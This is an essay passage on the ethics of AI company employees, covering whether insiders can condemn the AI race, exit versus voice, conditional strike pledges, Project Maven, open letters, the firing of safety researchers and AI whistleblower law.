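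Private criticism is a milder option. Eevee argued in 2023 that members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, shouldn't criticise each other's choice of employer unless asked. Eevee had in mind people who do safety work at AI companies, and thought that outsiders rarely know enough about someone's reasons to judge them. One commenter, Larks, objected that nobody waits for an invitation before telling a friend not to drive drunk. Another, levin, suggested that critics should politely explain why they think the job is harmful and see how the person responds. This approach seems right, because the critic may learn of a good reason for taking the job. If there isn't one, the employee is more likely to notice in a friendly conversation than a hostile one.

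### Can insiders condemn the race?

When Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, both his company and OpenAI were reportedly working on more powerful models. Listeners might have wondered whether he could fairly blame others for racing.

An AI developer would be a hypocrite if he blamed his rivals for something he excused in himself, but he can call for a rule without blaming anyone. A driver who speeds on a motorway where everybody speeds can vote for cameras that would catch him too without being a hypocrite, though he would be one if he called the other drivers reckless. In the comments on his essay *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger*, Soares approves of a similar statement by an imaginary AI developer. The developer says that nobody should be allowed to race towards superintelligence, that he is building it anyway because he expects to do it better than the next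 person, and that ideally all the AI companies would shut down.

The first and last parts of that statement apply to everyone equally. The middle part is a criticism of his rivals. If he really is more careful than they are, he isn't in the same moral position, and he may be entitled to criticise them. But he needs evidence that he is more careful, because his rivals say they are more careful than he is.

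An insider can also lack standing to criticize because she is taking part in the wrong, even if she blames herself as much as anyone. A getaway driver who tells the robbers that they should be ashamed is right, but they can fairly ask why she is still driving. Resigning removes that objection but not her responsibility for what she did before, so people who leave are in a stronger position if they also admit their part. Bengio acknowledges that his research helped to create the danger.

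None of this affects whether a warning is true. If a worker at a chemical plant tells the neighbours that a tank is leaking, they should get out even if he helped to cause the leak. They have more reason to listen to him than to most people, because he has seen the tank. AI staff know things about unreleased models that outsiders can't easily find out. Hubinger's warning was useful for that reason. He also said "we", so it didn't sound like an accusation against somebody else.

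But what insiders do can reasonably affect whether people believe them. Coxon noted that people often respond to their warnings by asking why they are still building AI if they really think it could kill everyone. One reader of *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger* thought that having so many safety-minded people at AI companies made it harder to convince the public that the situation is crazy. Insiders' warnings are more convincing if they give something up to make them, as Coxon did when he left before receiving his shares.

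Executives are also suspected of wanting regulation because it would keep smaller competitors out. The Bulgarian newspaper Стандарт reports in *Кръстникът на изкуствения интелект със спешен призив* that Bengio rejects this, arguing that a voluntary slowdown would cost the companies enormous sums. That is a good answer for a company that has slowed down, but it is less convincing for one that has only called for rules, which costs very little.

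Insiders can also mislead people by being too cautious. Another reader of the essay said that people who work on AI risk often privately wish development would stop, but worry that a badly designed halt would do harm. In public they say only that stopping is naive, so outsiders never hear that they would stop development if they could. An employee with these views can state both the wish and the worry, and explain why she stays in her job. People may think less of her for staying, but they will have a better idea of how dangerous she thinks her work is.

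## Protest, disclosure and collective refusal by employees

If an AI researcher says publicly that she wishes development would stop but keeps working, her employer can ignore her. Whether her objection changes anything depends on what she could do next and how many colleagues would join her.

### Leaving and speaking up

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two options for members of an organisation that is going wrong. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty, in his sense, is an attachment that makes people slower to leave and so more likely to complain first.

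Employees' protests get much of their force from the threat that they will quit, because an employer has little reason to listen to people who will stay whatever it does. But once they quit, they can no longer protest from inside. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railways kept providing poor service even as they lost traffic to lorries. The customers who would have complained loudest had switched to lorries, and public money covered the losses, so managers felt little pressure to improve.

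OpenAI may have had a similar experience when the founders of Anthropic left, since it lost some of its most worried staff and the race gained a competitor. This supports the common argument that careful people who leave hand the work to careless ones. However, a researcher who tells her managers that she could never leave, because her replacement would be worse, also tells them that they can safely ignore her. Hirschman saw the same trap in American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War and thought it more important to stay as the policy got worse.

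An employee can name in advance what would make her leave. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has said he would go if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks. That is an honest condition, but only Nanda can tell when it applies. A condition such as "I'll resign if you release this model before outsiders have tested it" puts more pressure on a company, because everyone can see whether the company has done so.

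Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that if a dozen top researchers threatened to walk out, their company would want to negotiate whether or not the law required it. A dozen cooks who made the same threat couldn't count on that response. So the employees who are least able to claim that somebody else would do their job also have the most power to change how the company does that work.

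### Stopping if enough others stop

Suppose ten researchers all think a training run is dangerous. Aisha will stop work even if nobody joins her. Two of her colleagues will each stop if at least two other people do. The remaining seven need three others, four others, and so on up to nine. If Aisha stops, nobody follows, because one person isn't enough for any of them. Her managers might conclude that the other nine don't mind the danger, although each of them would stop if everyone else did.

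Suppose somebody circulates a pledge that takes effect only when three people have signed it. Aisha and the two colleagues can sign safely, since each will have to act only if at least two others do. When those three stop, the colleague who needs three others joins them, then the one who needs four, and so on until all ten have stopped. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used thresholds like these in 1978 to explain why two very similar crowds can behave very differently.

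This example assumes that everyone is willing to strike if enough others do. Some would rather let their colleagues take the risk. Suppose a strike works only if thirty people join, each researcher would pay $200,000 to have the run delayed, and striking costs each striker $50,000. If exactly 29 others sign a pledge to strike, a researcher gains $150,000 by signing. If thirty or more others sign, the strike succeeds without her and signing costs her $50,000. A self-interested researcher should therefore sign only if there is more than a one-in-four chance that exactly 29 others sign, given that at least 29 do. Organisers can raise that chance by setting the threshold close to the number of people likely to sign, but then a few refusals can defeat the plan.

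A pledge can also include employees of a rival company. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, OpenAI's managers order a model design that is harder to monitor, arguing that Anthropic will otherwise build it first. OpenAI's staff ask Anthropic's staff whether they would strike if their company tried to build it. If both groups say they would strike, neither company has to fear that the other will build it first. Meta or a Chinese company could still build the design, and Astral Codex Ten concedes that such a deal might be on the edge of what the law allows. A conditional pledge is least useful where a single defector can cause all the harm, as in the experiment in which one person's greed killed all eight mice.

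### Project Maven and after

In 2018, Google was helping the Pentagon's Project Maven use AI to analyse drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel the work and promise never to build technology for war, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it wouldn't renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. It let the contract lapse but dropped the ban on weapons from its principles in 2025.

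The Pentagon continued Project Maven with other contractors. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70*, Maven has since enabled 20 people to do targeting work that used to take 2,000. The protest by Google's staff changed what Google did but did not stop the project. Premise 1 of the systemic argument, that the harm would have happened whoever held the positions, therefore looks right about Maven as a whole.

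One employee's refusal can sometimes change a company's practice. In 2024, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after the press covered the story, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, citing an online post, says that such agreements had bound more than 500 former employees and that his case influenced later legislation. His refusal worked because it exposed a practice that OpenAI couldn't defend in public, which refusing to write code wouldn't have done.

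That June, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter. According to NBC Washington's *Current and former OpenAI employees warn of AI's 'serious risks'*, they wanted companies to give up non-disparagement agreements, set up anonymous ways to reach boards and regulators, support open criticism, and not retaliate against people who went public after internal reporting had failed. OpenAI replied that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial", but this did not commit it to meeting any of the demands.

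### The letter of July 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had about ninety times as many signatories. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Governments and companies could use those tools later if they had to, so the many headlines that described the letter as a call to slow down were not quite right. One version carries 1,171 names, and the count had reached 1,224 when thezvi wrote *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. That post quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

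The signatories agree on little beyond the request itself. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberately pacing AI would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he would rather have a plan than panic, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

It was an odd protest, since the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI both signed it. Nobody who signed promised to stop doing anything. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, commented that it helps establish common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate, and that is probably its main value. The nine researchers who didn't follow Aisha lacked that kind of knowledge about one another.

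The companies' responses to the employees didn't oblige them to do anything. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported that OpenAI agreed that pacing might become necessary and hoped to contribute to government-led work. Anthropic was glad to see broad agreement, Meta declined to comment and Google hadn't yet responded.

After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, staff at several companies urged their executives to pause, and Altman told OpenAI employees that he was willing to slow down alongside rivals, The Irish Times reported. Amodei made his promise about outside evaluators four days after the resignation, and by mid-October Anthropic had given six METR researchers employee-level access, according to the security specialists quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access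 to assess AI risks*. One of the specialists, Jacob Krell, welcomed the step but said that six people cannot audit a frontier lab. Still, the access is a real change, whereas Altman only made an offer, and the timing suggests that pressure from staff contributed to it.

### Organising and testifying

Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff the same week Coxon resigned. It aims to help workers act together to hold companies to their safety commitments, and she asked those who stayed in their jobs to think about "how to use your leverage in staying". Astral Codex Ten suggests some demands a group like this could make, such as a deadline for bringing in independent evaluators or figures on how a company divides its computing power. These are good demands because staff could tell whether the company had met them. Neither Astral Codex Ten nor The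 Irish Times gives a membership figure, so it is hard to judge how much leverage the Coalition has.

Other insiders have publicly described what they believe. The non-profit Palisade Research recorded 22 interviews with current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and has published twelve of them at frominside.ai. SMARTmania reports that Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and that Nanda puts it at 10% or more. Jeffrey Ladish said he left Anthropic because AI needs real government oversight. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her.

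Palisade admits that these people aren't typical, because it found them through its own contacts and safety staff are overrepresented. But their fears aren't unusual in the field. In a larger survey by AI Impacts, 1,489 respondents gave a median estimate of 10% for the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, although only about a tenth of those it contacted took part.

Irving also disputes the July letter's premise that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. He told Reuters that companies exaggerate how much of the problem is coordination and that they could stop unilaterally. If he is right, staff should direct more of their demands at their own employers rather than at Washington.

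### What keeps insiders quiet

Employees of AI companies often receive a large part of their pay in shares, and while a company is private, they can usually sell them only when the company arranges a sale. Sayidali and colleagues point out how much power this gives the employer. An employee who leaves early loses her unvested shares, as Coxon did, and Kokotajlo nearly lost shares he had already earned.

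Confidentiality agreements can silence people even when no court would enforce them. A US government audit found in March 2026 that broad agreements discourage reporting because employees don't know the agreements are unenforceable. An employee may also doubt that she could afford to defend herself if the company sued, since she would have to pay lawyers for years to win the case.

Employees who protest may also fear dismissal. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face hack, and Korbak was the technical contact for the outside investigators. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports both sides. Balesni said the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang,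 who coined the word "pacing" for the idea behind the July letter, said OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email, which she had once had access to for work. OpenAI said that all three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns.

OpenAI may have fired the employees for good reasons that it can't publish. But the firings could frighten the remaining staff either way, because they can't tell which conversations with outsiders are safe. OpenAI could reduce the damage by writing down what employees may tell an evaluator.

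### What the law protects

California's *SB 53* (2025) is the first US state law to protect AI whistleblowers. It forbids frontier AI developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a serious danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. If an employee shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

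The protection has narrow limits:

- It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and stumbles on a danger probably falls outside it, as do contractors. An older California law still protects her if she reports that the company has broken the law.
- The danger must involve a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage.
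- The list of people whom an employee may tell includes no journalists and no outside evaluators. So even if Balesni's account is right, this law doesn't seem to protect what he said to METR.
- Courts can order a company to stop retaliating and to pay legal fees, but the law doesn't spell out back pay or damages.

Under California's new AI law, an employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that a risk is real. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, overstates the burden by suggesting that whistleblowers would have to show that it is. Luskin also calls the law's threshold of harm too high. An employee who fears extinction easily meets that threshold, but the law does not protect one who finds something smaller, such as a careless test, that might later contribute to a catastrophe.

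A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, was still pending on 5 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It would cover former employees and contractors too, and would protect warnings about substantial and specific dangers that aren't yet illegal. Sayidali and colleagues find three gaps in the bill. It wouldn't punish a company merely for imposing a gagging clause, though American financial regulators can do this. It also leaves out unpaid outside testers and doesn't clearly forbid a company to take back shares.

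California's protections might not last. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, another federal bill, would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. A revision published on 19 November would generally let states keep laws that are at least as protective as the federal law, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff).

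American labour law bars employers from firing two or more workers for acting together over their working conditions, even if the workers have no recognised union. Astral Codex Ten notes that staffing of safety teams and protection for whistleblowers could count as working conditions. The risk of human extinction probably doesn't count, because extinction would be no worse for AI workers than for everybody else. Staff who strike over that risk alone would therefore have to rely on being hard to replace to keep their jobs.

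### What staff owe, and how much it may cost them

Young thought that people who take part in an unjust system share a responsibility to change it together. For employees who stay at an AI company, the least demanding part of that responsibility is to inform themselves. Reading the company's own safety reports takes a few evenings, and few people could call this too much to ask when the risk falls on everybody.

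Objecting is riskier, since it can annoy the people who decide on promotions, but it can work. According to Wiblin in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal law that would have stopped states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans or report incidents. After heavy public criticism, the company said it would rewrite the part about state powers, though the new version apparently would not let states halt a dangerous model. Wiblin urges Anthropic's staff to keep up the pressure. An objection should go to someone who can act on it, preferably in writing. The *Challenger* engineers objected clearly, but their objections never reached the senior officials who made the final decision.

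Disclosure outside the company needs a stronger reason. The philosopher Richard De George, writing about engineers and unsafe cars, argued that an employee may go public if the danger is serious, she has told her superiors and she has exhausted internal channels. He thought she has a duty to do so only if she also has evidence that would convince an impartial observer, and good reason to think that going public will bring a change worth the risk to her.

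De George's conditions are sensible for a design fault that managers have known about for years, but they fit AI less well. A company might start using a dangerous model internally within days, and Astral Codex Ten warns that someone who complains internally and later leaks is easy to identify. An employee with a well-founded fear of an imminent disaster shouldn't have to wait for a committee. She also needs less proof to approach a regulator, who can investigate in confidence, than to approach a newspaper. She shouldn't reveal more than the warning requires to either, because some details could help people misuse the model.

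If an employee shares her colleagues' fears, it is harder to justify refusing a conditional pledge than any of these other actions. She can't object that her sacrifice would be pointless, because she doesn't have to make it unless enough others do. But she has no duty to join every effort. Some AI workers joked to reporters in September that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed. A pledge deserves her support if it makes an achievable demand, sets a realistic threshold and keeps signatories' names private until it reaches that threshold.

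It is hard to say how much an employee should sacrifice to go public. Suppose that doing so has one chance in a thousand of reducing the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. With 8 billion people alive, that would prevent 8,000 expected deaths. If it cost her $2 million, she would be paying $250 per death prevented. By that arithmetic almost no financial sacrifice is too great, but the same reasoning would require strangers with similar odds of success to give up everything they own. Most people would admire Kokotajlo's gamble without blaming someone who couldn't face it, especially if that person had children to support or a visa that depended on the job.

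People are obliged to sacrifice more to stop contributing to a harm than to prevent one that others cause. A factory owner needn't spend half his fortune cleaning up a river that others have polluted, but he can't keep polluting it himself just because a filter would cost that much. The same applies to an engineer whose company wants to hide a failed safety test. If speaking to the press would ruin her, she may be free to stay silent in public, but she must not help write a misleading report about the test, even if she would lose her job for refusing.
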